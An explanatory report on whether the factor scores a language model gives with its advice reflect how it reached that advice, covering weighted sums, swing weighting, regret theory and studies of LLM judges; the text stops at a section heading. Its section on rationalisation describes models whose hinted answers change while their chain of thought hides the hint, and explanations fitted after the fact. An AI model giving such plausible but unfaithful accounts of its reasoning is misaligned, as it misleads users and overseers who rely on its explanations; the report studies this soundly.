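# Scored reasons for language model advice, and whether they explain the advice

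## What is a model asked for when it scores its reasons?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can advise a person choosing between options and score the considerations behind its advice. For example, someone who asks whether to leave a job may get the answer "stay", with scores of 8 out of 10 for low risk and 4 for long-term benefit. The option the model advises is its *recommendation*. A *factor* (some of the literature says attribute or criterion) is a consideration on which options can differ, such as risk, regret or ease of implementation, and a *factor score* is the number the model gives for it. These scores may reflect how the model arrived at its advice, or the model may have fitted them to advice it would have given anyway. Much recent research tries to find out which.

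A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, including its own output, then picks one, appends it and repeats. If the recommendation comes before the scores, the model writes the scores as a continuation of text that already contains the recommendation, and vice versa. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such reasoning systems have become mainstream since January 2025. They do substantially better at hard mathematics, coding and science because they generate and compare several answers in the chain of thought before they settle on one.

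This procedure does not record why the model chose as it did. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's explanation comes from the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, and so is unlikely to be genuine introspection. That may be a little too strong, because a model writing a later token can draw on internal states it computed for earlier ones, and those states could contain traces of what influenced the choice. Experiments are needed to test whether the model uses any such traces when it scores factors.

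### Rating, weight and decisiveness

A score such as "Risk: 8" can mean three things. It can be a *rating* of how risky an option is. It can be an *importance weight*, meaning how much risk counted in the choice, regardless of which option does better on it. Or it can measure *decisiveness*, meaning how far risk settled the particular case.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, distinguish ratings, importance weights and decisiveness in a study where models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each drug has a level (low, medium or high) for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. These levels serve as ratings, and the researchers assign them. The importance weight is a coefficient that they estimate from the model's choices over many cases. To measure decisiveness, they ask the model, in a new conversation where it cannot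 see its earlier choice, to give each attribute a number between 0 and 1 for that pair of drugs. A 0.9 for safety means that the difference in safety matters a great deal to this choice, whichever drug is safer. The researchers add a plus or minus sign afterwards to show the direction. A reader who mistook the 0.9 for a rating would conclude that the recommended drug was very safe, when it could be the less safe of the two.

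Weight and decisiveness are easier to confuse. Confusing them is a common beginner's error in multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options that do well on different things. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service handbook, warns against asking people to weight a criterion by its name alone, because they will give something like safety a very high weight even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Another piece of British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is rightly important to them, but if all the cars on their list score about the same for safety, it cannot help them choose.

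The remedy in both documents is *swing weighting*, in which people weight each criterion by how much the step from the worst option to the best on that criterion matters to them. A swing weight therefore partly reflects how decisive a criterion is, because it depends on which options are being compared. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments comparing three ways of eliciting weights. Contrary to the standard theory, the weights people gave when asked directly about importance did not respond to how widely the outcomes varied.

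Consumer researchers have had the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common methods for measuring how important an attribute is to people, and found a lack of validity among them. They concluded that importance has several dimensions and that different methods measure different ones. Methods aimed at the same dimension agreed reasonably well. The review concerns people, but the word "importance" is also ambiguous in a prompt to a language model. A model may therefore give different scores for the importance of risk in response to two prompts, without either score being wrong.

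### The weighted sum, and a choice between two jobs

The usual way to combine ratings and weights is the *weighted sum*. Multiply an option's rating on each factor by the weight of that factor, and add up the products:

V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + (v3 × w3) + …

Here each v is a rating, each w is a weight, the weights add up to 1, and V is the option's overall value. The option with the highest V is chosen.

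In an invented example, someone is choosing between staying in a job (A) and joining a startup (B), and a model rates each option on four factors from 0 to 10, where a higher score is always better.

| Factor | A: stay | B: startup | Weight | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Long-term benefit | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Low regret | 5 | 7 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
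| Ease | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 5.2 | 6.9 | 1.0 | +1.7 |

If every factor counts equally, the ratings add up to 26 for A and 23 for B, so A wins. With the weights in the table, B wins by 6.9 to 5.2. Because the same ratings can support opposite advice, the ratings alone don't explain the recommendation, even if each one is sound.

The last column multiplies each weight by the difference between the two ratings, which is also how Freedman and Toni calculate each attribute's contribution to a choice. Long-term benefit mainly determines the decision, low regret supports it slightly, and the other two factors favor the other option.

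Each kind of score can be right while the others are wrong. The model might give all eight ratings accurately and then report that risk counted most, when risk had a weight of 0.1. It might report correctly that long-term benefit had half the weight and still be wrong to rate the startup 8 on it, because the firm is about to run out of money. A heavily weighted factor is also not necessarily decisive. If A's rating for long-term benefit rose from 4 to 8, the two jobs would tie on that factor. It would keep its weight of 0.5 but contribute nothing to the difference between the jobs, and A would win by 7.2 to 6.9. If the jobs tied on everything except risk, risk would decide the choice with a weight of only 0.1.

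A single recommendation also does not determine the weights. Suppose the weights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. B would still win, by 6.6 to 5.5, but the largest contribution would come from low regret (+1.2) rather than long-term benefit (+0.8). Someone who saw only the ratings and the advice could not tell which set of weights was used, so researchers estimate a model's weights from many choices.

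A small shift in the weights can change which option wins. The British guidance on options appraisal gives an example with four options, in which the weights of the four criteria change from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10. The leading option's score falls from 85 points to 82.5, and another option passes it with 83.

The arithmetic can go wrong even before the scores are weighted. Some scales run in the opposite direction from others. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of distance to a main road, where a higher number is worse. The same is true of "risk" but not of "low risk", so adding up scores without checking the direction of each scale could favour riskier options. A rating given directly from judgement also combines how an option performs with how much people value that performance. In the handbook's example of a call-handling system, going from 80 to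 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. When a model rates the startup 8 for long-term benefit, the score likewise combines a forecast with a judgement of how good the forecast outcome would be.

The weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two factors does not depend on a third. People often break this assumption, and the handbook treats the reply "it depends" as the warning sign. For example, a person with a year's savings might gladly trade security for prospects, but refuse the same trade with no savings. The handbook presents the method as a way to work out what someone should choose if they are consistent with their stated preferences, not as a description of how people decide. A language model may also reach its advice without computing a weighted sum, so this report uses the formula to interpret the scores and does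 not assume that the model follows it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and rationalisation

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Factor scores are faithful to the degree that they match what produced the recommendation, but they can be plausible without matching it, as long as readers find them persuasive.

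Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people cannot see the model's reasoning process. If they could, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them,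 because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore counts usefulness to the reader, or *utility*, as a third quality.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, but it comes in degrees. Because every explanation simplifies and so loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They call for a graded standard, under which an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for a certain task or range of cases. Factor scores could hardly meet a stricter one, since four numbers leave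 out most of a computation that may involve billions of parameters.

A *post-hoc rationalisation* is a justification fitted to a choice that was made on other grounds. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one might be detected. A model is told that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It answers "to be helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. If the text is changed to say that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the answer changes to "to take credit", the added word must have caused the change, because nothing else is different. A faithful explanation should therefore mention the secrecy. If the explanation still cites generosity instead, it does not reflect the reason for the new answer. A *counterfactual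 test* changes one feature of a case in this way and holds the rest fixed.

A model that gives its reasons before its answer may still be rationalising. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post hoc" (Latin for "after this") for cases where the model's answer is already determined before the chain of thought begins, and calls that answer "pre-committed".

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this inside three fairly small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured a certain answer, and picked out cases where the hint changed the answer but the chain of thought never mentioned it. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations just before the first word of reasoning. It predicted which answers the hint would change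 about as well as another language model, GPT-5 nano, that had read the entire chain of thought. Much of the outcome was evidently predictable before the reasoning started, although this does not prove that the reasoning had no effect. When a model lists factor scores before a recommendation, the recommendation could likewise be largely predictable before the scores are written.

Agreement between the scores and the advice also does not establish that the scores explain the advice. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues that observation alone cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact, even when every step in a chain of reasoning is consistent with the next. Distinguishing them requires changing a step and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the job example, lowering the startup's long-term benefit from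 8 to 3 should reverse the advice, because B's total falls to 4.4 against 5.2 for A. If the model still recommends the startup, then either that score or the weights did not have the role they appeared to have.

What counts as faithful depends partly on whether the scores come before or after the recommendation. Cheah and colleagues distinguish *causal* faithfulness, where the answer depends on the reasons the model wrote down, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the reasons reflect how the model decided. Scores that come after the recommendation cannot have caused it, so they can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

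A rationalisation can still be a good argument. Suppose the model recommended the startup because the user had sounded excited about it, but justified the advice by the startup's better prospects. The scores would be unfaithful, but the prospects might still be an excellent reason to go. A faithful reason can also be a poor one. If a model advised staying because it gave ease half of the total weight, and reported exactly that, the report would be faithful even though this is a poor way to plan a career. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly note that a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it reached that answer.

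They propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh, for example by having it set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaving the decision to the doctor. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions seem slightly at odds, and the second seems too strong for a claim that the reader can check independently. The person with the job offer can look into the startup's finances without knowing how the model works, but that won't show whether the model would have given the same answer to someone who sounded less excited.

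## How are factor scores elicited?

No published study appears to have asked a model to score exactly risk, long-term benefit, regret and ease of implementation, and then tested those scores against its advice. But similar studies using other factors show how much the scores depend on how researchers ask for them.

### Four formats

The table shows four ways to ask a model about its factors, with the answers that fit the ratings and weights in the job example.

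| Request | Answer in the job example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important factor | Long-term benefit | How far ahead of the others it was, and what spoke against the advice |
| Score every factor for each option | 8 and 3 for low risk, 4 and 8 for long-term benefit, and so on | How much each factor counted |
| Split 100 points among the factors | 10, 50, 30 and 10 | Which job each factor favours |
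| List the factors with a direction | Long-term benefit and regret favour the startup; risk and ease favour staying | How strongly each one does so |

Directions alone produce a tie here, two factors against two, although the weighted sum clearly favours the startup.

When the model splits 100 points, it can give more to one factor only by taking points from another. The points can still mean two different things. If they are importance weights, the correct split is 10, 50, 30 and 10. If they measure how decisive each factor was, regardless of which job it favoured, they should be proportional to the sizes of the four contributions (0.5, 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4), which gives about 14, 57, 17 and 11. Both splits are valid, but regret gets 30 points in the first and 17 in the second. Asking the model to name a single factor is ambiguous in the same way.

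In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave models short scenarios, such as a council considering a plan for bike lanes, and asked how strongly they would recommend approving the plan, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). In a separate request, they asked the same about postponing the plan to study it further. For another task, they asked the models to list the three most important factors and mark each as favouring a positive outcome, a negative outcome, or neither. That wording suits a forecast, but for a choice between two jobs, a designer would have to ask which job each factor favours.

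In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the two recommendation scores rarely added up to 100. Their sum averaged about 63 for GPT-5.4, and six of the seven models fell short of 100 by 13 to 70 points. When the models rated the significance of opportunities and of risks, the two scores added up to more than 100 for every model, by 16 to 42 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when making recommendations but optimistic when weighing opportunities against risks.

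The numbers don't support this reading, because the measure is the sum of the two scores minus 100, which stays the same if the scores trade places. A model that gives action 20 and inaction 40 gets the same result as one that gives action 40 and inaction 20, though only the first is cautious. The task on opportunities and risks is also in some doubt, because the paper describes it as a pair of 0 to 100 ratings but prints the prompt that asks for three factors and no numbers. The pilot does show that a designer can't infer the score for one option from the score for the other. A model that gives "join the startup" 30 out of 100 may also give "stay" a low score, rather than 70.

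### Who chooses the factors

If the model chooses the factors, it can bring up something the designer had not thought of, but it may list different factors each time, which makes its answers hard to compare. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes *UniScore*, a system in which the user chooses the criteria instead and writes a prompt for each, with a definition, guidelines and a scale from 1 to 5. For product reviews, the criteria might include the reviewer's expertise and how specific the review is. The system calculates purely quantitative criteria, such as the number of words, without asking the model. Someone comparing jobs could likewise take salary and commuting time from the offers and ask the model to score only the rest.

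Researchers can also impose a fixed list of factors. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, written with the help of language models. In one, a pesticide dealer's products are poisoning the local rivers, but his father opposes a change of trade and his competitors threaten a boycott. The tested model has to say what it would do and give reasons from five perspectives: consequences, justifiability, risk trade-offs, responsibility and feasibility. It answers in free text, so two other models judge the answer by counting how many points it covers from a human-checked list, which has about 13 points for each possible course of action. On a sample of 500 answers, the judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.74 to 0.86, depending on the perspective).

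The eight models that Hao and colleagues tested scored about 63 or 64 out of 100 on justifiability and responsibility, but only 52 or 53 on feasibility. These scores measure how thorough a model was, not how much each factor affected its advice. A model might mention only one practical obstacle and reject a plan because of it. Since the prompt requires all five perspectives, a paragraph about risk does not show that the model would have considered risk without being asked.

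Naming the factors can also change the advice. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 307 moral dilemmas, each with two original options, a compromise between them, and a fourth that reframes the conflict. They told the models to evaluate whether each option is ethical, is feasible in practice and helps resolve the conflict, and then to answer with a single letter. The evaluations don't appear in the answer, so nobody can compare them with the choice.

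Choi and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models with different criteria in the prompt. Under the original prompt, the models chose the compromise or the reframed option 58 per cent of the time on average. Under a neutral prompt, the average fell to 49 per cent, and every model's rate dropped. When the prompt emphasised conflict resolution, the average was 60 per cent. GPT-4o chose these options 41 per cent of the time when ethics was the only criterion and 59 per cent of the time with conflict resolution.

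Asking a model for factor scores before it makes a recommendation can influence the recommendation that the scores are supposed to explain. Someone who tells a model to consider risk before it advises on a job offer may get more cautious advice than someone who doesn't mention risk. Asking for the scores after the recommendation avoids this problem, but then the recommendation may influence the scores.

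### One request or several

When a model scores four factors in one reply, the earlier scores are part of the text it uses to produce the later ones, so a very favourable first score could raise the others. People show a similar *halo effect* when their overall impression of someone influences how they rate that person's separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares scoring all criteria together with scoring them one at a time, and uses the second method for its main tests because of the halo effect.

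The order of the factors can also affect their scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score stories on six criteria and article summaries on four, and varied the order in which the prompt listed the criteria. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests, so the effect is very common, though not necessarily large. A designer who wants all the scores in one reply can repeat the request with the factors in different orders and average the results.

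Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, requested each score separately to test whether a model could supply the ratings for a multi-criteria decision analysis, which usually takes a lot of expert time. In each request, they described to GPT-4 one local climate policy, such as a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers, and one criterion, such as health or convenience, and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. With 13 policies and 11 criteria, a full table needs 143 ratings. They then weighted the criteria equally and ranked the policies using TOPSIS, a formula that favours options close to the best scores and far from the worst.

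For comparison, members of the research team, mainly students, scored a similar set of policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. When the researchers applied the same formula to both sets of scores, the same four policies came top in the same order. The rankings differed more lower down. Of the 11 policies in both sets, only one was in the bottom four of both rankings, and food rescue programmes came fifth with the human scores but second to last with GPT-4's. Bina and colleagues reasonably treat the model's scores as a first draft for people to discuss and revise.

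In this design the scores completely explain the ranking, because they were the formula's only input. But GPT-4 never recommended a policy itself. It might have chosen a different policy from the top-ranked one if asked, and the study doesn't test this.

Separate requests can also hide the model's earlier recommendation from it, which is why Freedman and Toni collected their decisiveness scores in a fresh context. The drawback is that the model then judges the case again instead of explaining its earlier answer. Its scores are informative about the earlier recommendation only if it would judge the case the same way both times.

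A model can give its score before or after the justification. *OptimismBench* puts the score before one or two sentences of reasoning, so the written reasons can't have influenced the score. In the replies that Bina and colleagues print, GPT-4 discussed a policy's strengths and weaknesses before rating it, so those reasons could have influenced the rating.

### The scale and its direction

Bina and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 what a 1 or a 10 meant. When rating how much the leaf blower ban would reduce emissions, it defined 1 as "negligible impact" and 10 as "transformative climate mitigation", then gave the ban "4 to 5". If it defined the scale differently in its next reply, the two ratings would not be comparable.

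Defining the scale in the prompt should help make scores more consistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made models' scores more consistent across differently worded prompts, but did much less to improve how well the scores distinguished better answers from worse ones.

The prompt also has to make clear whether a high number is good or bad. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a model rates answers from 1 to 5 for "Actionability" and "Riskiness", among other things, and gives an overall score. A 5 for actionability is presumably good, but the label "Riskiness" alone doesn't make clear whether a 5 means the answer is very risky or handles risk well.

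Such a mix-up can reverse a recommendation. With equal weights, the ratings in the job example favour staying by 26 to 23. Suppose the model instead rated "risk" from 0 to 10, with 10 as the most dangerous, and gave staying a 2 and the startup a 7. If the user added these numbers to the others without reversing them, the startup would win by 27 to 20. "Regret" has the same problem, so "low regret" is the safer label.

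Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how much the scale alone affects scores. They had ten models rate over 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative they were) and over 500 for toxicity, using four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. They also varied how detailed the prompt was, converted all the scores to the 1 to 7 scale, and compared them with human ratings.

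With the model and the level of detail held fixed, changing the scale shifted a model's average error by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5 per cent of the range. That shift was for toxicity. The average shift was 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the difference, and without it the average for toxicity dropped to 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is probably because models treat 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence might then get a 0, which converts to a 4 out of 7.

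Risk scores could have the same problem, because a risk of −3 has no obvious meaning. A model might give a very safe job 0 and a dangerous one 3, using only half of the scale. This would shrink the difference between the jobs and make risk look less decisive than it was. Raising every score by the same amount would not affect a comparison, because the increases would cancel out.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the scale did, shifting the average error by up to 0.53 points for toxicity and 0.39 for sentiment. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by more than a third. Averaging is useful for rating the options accurately but less useful for explaining a recommendation, because the average doesn't describe how any one model reached its advice.

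### Why regret overlaps with the other factors

Even with a well-designed scale, a model can't score the four factors in the job example independently, because they overlap. This is clearest for regret. In 1982 David Bell, in one paper, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in another, proposed what became known as regret theory. They suggested that people who choose under uncertainty care about what they will get and also about how it will compare with what they gave up. In Loomes and Sugden's version, the value of getting outcome x after turning down outcome y is

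m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

Here c is the value of an outcome considered alone. R is positive (rejoicing) if the outcome is better than the one the person turned down, and negative (regret) if it is worse. The person then averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose staying is worth 6 whatever happens, while the startup is worth 10 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Someone who stays misses out on 4 points if the startup succeeds, so the expected regret of staying is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Someone who joins ends up 4 points worse off than if they had stayed if the startup fails, so the expected regret of joining is lower, at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

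If the chance of success drops to 40 per cent, the two figures swap, and staying involves less regret. If the chance stays at 60 per cent but success is worth 14 instead of 10, the expected shortfall from staying doubles to 4.8. Changing only the risk or only the long-term benefit therefore changes the regret as well.

Scoring regret alongside expected value may even count the same advantage twice. In the original example, the startup is better by 0.8 on both regret (1.6 against 2.4) and expected value (6.8 against 6). The two differences are always equal if regret is proportional to the shortfall. Regret adds anything new only if large shortfalls hurt disproportionately, as Loomes and Sugden supposed.

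Bina and colleagues applied nine rules to their human scores. One of them, *minimax regret*, chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available score is smallest. The best score on every criterion was 5, so each shortfall was 5 minus the policy's own score. The rule therefore ranked all 21 policies in the same order as ranking them by their lowest scores.

Other factors also overlap. When a model rates the startup's long-term benefit, it may already have allowed for the startup's chance of failure. In *D2VBench*, "risk trade-offs" covers long-term risks and "feasibility" includes the risks of carrying out a plan, so the same risk can fall under both.

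As a result, there is no clear way to say how much each factor contributed to a recommendation. Suppose that bad news about the startup's finances lowers its rating for low risk from 3 to 1, and its rating for low regret from 7 to 5. With the original weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the startup's total falls by 0.2 because of risk and by 0.6 because of regret. Three-quarters of the drop appears under regret, even though the news was entirely about risk. Risk accounts for 0.2 points of the drop if we count only the change in its own rating, but for all 0.8 if we also count its effect on regret.

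Narrower definitions can reduce the overlap. For example, "risk" could mean the chance of losing one's income within two years, and "long-term benefit" could mean career prospects if the startup survives. Regret is harder to separate because it is by definition a comparison. If a request describes only one option, as in the study of climate policies, the model has to fill in what the person would be giving up. If a third job offer arrives, the regret scores for the first two jobs may change even though the jobs themselves are the same.

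## Do the factor scores add up to the recommendation?

Factor scores should at least be consistent with the advice they accompany. To test this, researchers look for a set of weights that, applied to the model's own scores, reproduces its recommendations. This is a weak test because the weights need not be sensible.

Some set of weights fits nearly any single recommendation, because if the recommended option leads on even one factor, putting almost all the weight on that factor makes it win. Several recommendations together are harder to fit. Suppose a model compares pairs of flats and scores each flat from 0 to 10 for location and affordability. In the first pair, flat B leads flat A by 4 points on location and trails by 5 on affordability, and the model recommends B. Location must then have more than 1.25 times the weight of affordability. In the second pair, B leads by 3 on location and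 trails by 2 on affordability, but the model recommends A, so location must have less than two-thirds of the weight of affordability. No single pair of weights fits both recommendations.

Most of the evidence comes from *LLM judges*, which are language models that grade or compare texts. A judge that scores two replies on several criteria and then picks the better one is doing something close to advising, but advice differs in three ways. A judge is usually told to use only a fixed list of criteria, while an adviser may have good reasons to go beyond the list. The weights in good advice should vary with the person, whereas a judge can apply one standard to every text. And hard decisions usually involve a trade-off, such as a safer job with worse prospects, while the good qualities of a text often go together.

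### Schematic adherence

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure called *schematic adherence*, the share of variation in a model's overall verdicts that its own factor scores can account for. They applied it to four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. For each query, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer.

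The prompt lists five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each one, the judge writes a short justification and picks one of five grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The judge must then consider how much each criterion should count for this task and give an overall verdict on the same scale. It gives all six grades in one reply, with the verdict last.

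Feuer and colleagues convert the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and fit a linear regression:

o = β0 + β1f1 + β2f2 + β3f3 + β4f4 + β5f5 + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is a factor score, and ε is the part of the verdict that the equation misses. The regression finds the values of β, which act as weights, that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual verdicts. The measure of fit is

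R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their average)

For example, suppose a model's overall scores for four options are 4, 3, 5 and 8, and the best weights predict 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The average score is 5, and the squared distances from it are 1, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 14. R² is therefore 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71.

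A second regression adds the square of each factor score and the product of every pair. The squares let a factor matter more at the extremes, as safety might if it counted only when an answer was dangerous, and the products let one factor's influence depend on another. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values. In practice this is always the second, because the second equation includes every term in the first and so can't fit the same data worse.

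| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

The factor scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and about a tenth of the variation in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Adding the squares and products of the scores to the linear equation explains at most 0.04 more of the variation, so simple curves and interactions contribute little. All four judges are old models, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

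Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the criteria as instructed. But part of the unexplained variance could come from the regression, which uses the same weights for all 500 queries even though judges are instructed to adjust the weights to each task. Even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly would therefore have an R² below 1.

Unreadable replies are another possible cause. When the software couldn't extract a grade, it recorded a tie. This happened for 0.06 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's grades, but for 8 to 40 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setting. These ties could lower R² if only the factor scores were affected, or raise it if the verdict became a tie too. But QwQ-32B's rate was about 5 per cent at most, and its factor scores still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

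The follow-up *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses the square root of 1 − R² as a measure of bias. It attributes high values mostly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design rather than to failures of a particular judge. Benchmark design can't be the whole explanation, because the original study ran all four judges without reasoning on the same queries and answers, and their R² still ranged from 0.10 to 0.74.

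The fit looks far better after averaging. When Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking of the models it had judged, the linear R² rose to 0.998. They argue that the ranking hides the uncertainty in the individual verdicts. It also covered only about a dozen models, and five factors can fit that few data points closely without explaining much. For someone who asks for advice once, the relevant fit is the one for single verdicts.

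### Factor collapse and the halo effect

Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. They call this *factor collapse*, because supposedly separate factors behave almost like one. If a model's scores for risk, long-term benefit, regret and ease always rose and fell together, a reader would learn little more from the four scores than from a single overall score. Conciseness scores were less correlated with the others, but they had little influence on the verdicts.

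Factor collapse could weaken the excuse that the judges were adjusting their weights. If all the factors correlated at 0.93 in individual judgements, almost any positive weights would produce nearly the same overall score. Fixed weights would then explain about 86 per cent of the variation (0.93 squared) even if the judge changed its weights for every query. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the correlations are between individual judgements or between averages for each model. Averages correlate more strongly because random errors cancel out, so the correlations between individual judgements could be below 0.93 and the excuse may still hold.

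Some model judges do distinguish between factors in their scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured how closely the scores on four criteria for summaries agreed with one another. On average, the agreement was about as low for two model judges as for human experts, although the judges grouped the criteria differently. The criteria whose scores agreed most were not always those with the most similar features inside the models. A model may therefore distinguish factors internally even when their scores move together.

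Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. Students who write well often do well on both grammar and argument, and an accurate rater's scores would reflect that. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real correlation in an audit of essay scoring, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, using the exam's five criteria. The raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the models, compared with 0.64 for the human scores.

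Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model to remove the real correlation. This statistical model estimates each essay's overall quality, each rater's severity and each criterion's difficulty, and uses them to predict every score. Suppose it predicts that a rater will give an essay 120 for grammar and 100 for argument, but the rater gives 160 and 140, both 40 points higher than predicted. If a rater's deviations on different criteria go in the same direction across many essays, the rater's general impression of each essay is probably affecting all of its scores. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between these deviations. The method isn't perfect, because two criteria may have a real connection that a single estimate of overall quality doesn't capture.

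The models' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, which suggested that models have at least as much halo as people.

However, the models and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had models score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, the result reversed.

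| Comparison | Models | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.15–0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00–0.07 and 0.26 |
| Same essays, first English set | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English set | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as replacing the first, but considers the question unresolved. The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the statistical model now included the language models' scores. This probably happened because the language models far outnumbered the two human raters, so their scores largely determined the estimate of each essay's quality. A human who disagreed with the language models about an essay would then seem to have a halo. If so, the second comparison is unfair to the humans.

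Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the halo. When six of the cheaper models rescored 125 essays this way, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

The same approach could work for advice if several models scored the same set of decisions. High correlations might be more suspicious there, because when a choice is hard, each option tends to be better on some factors and worse on others. If a model rates one job higher on everything, that job may be clearly better, or the model's overall preference may have affected every score.

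### Agreeing on the factors but not on the verdict

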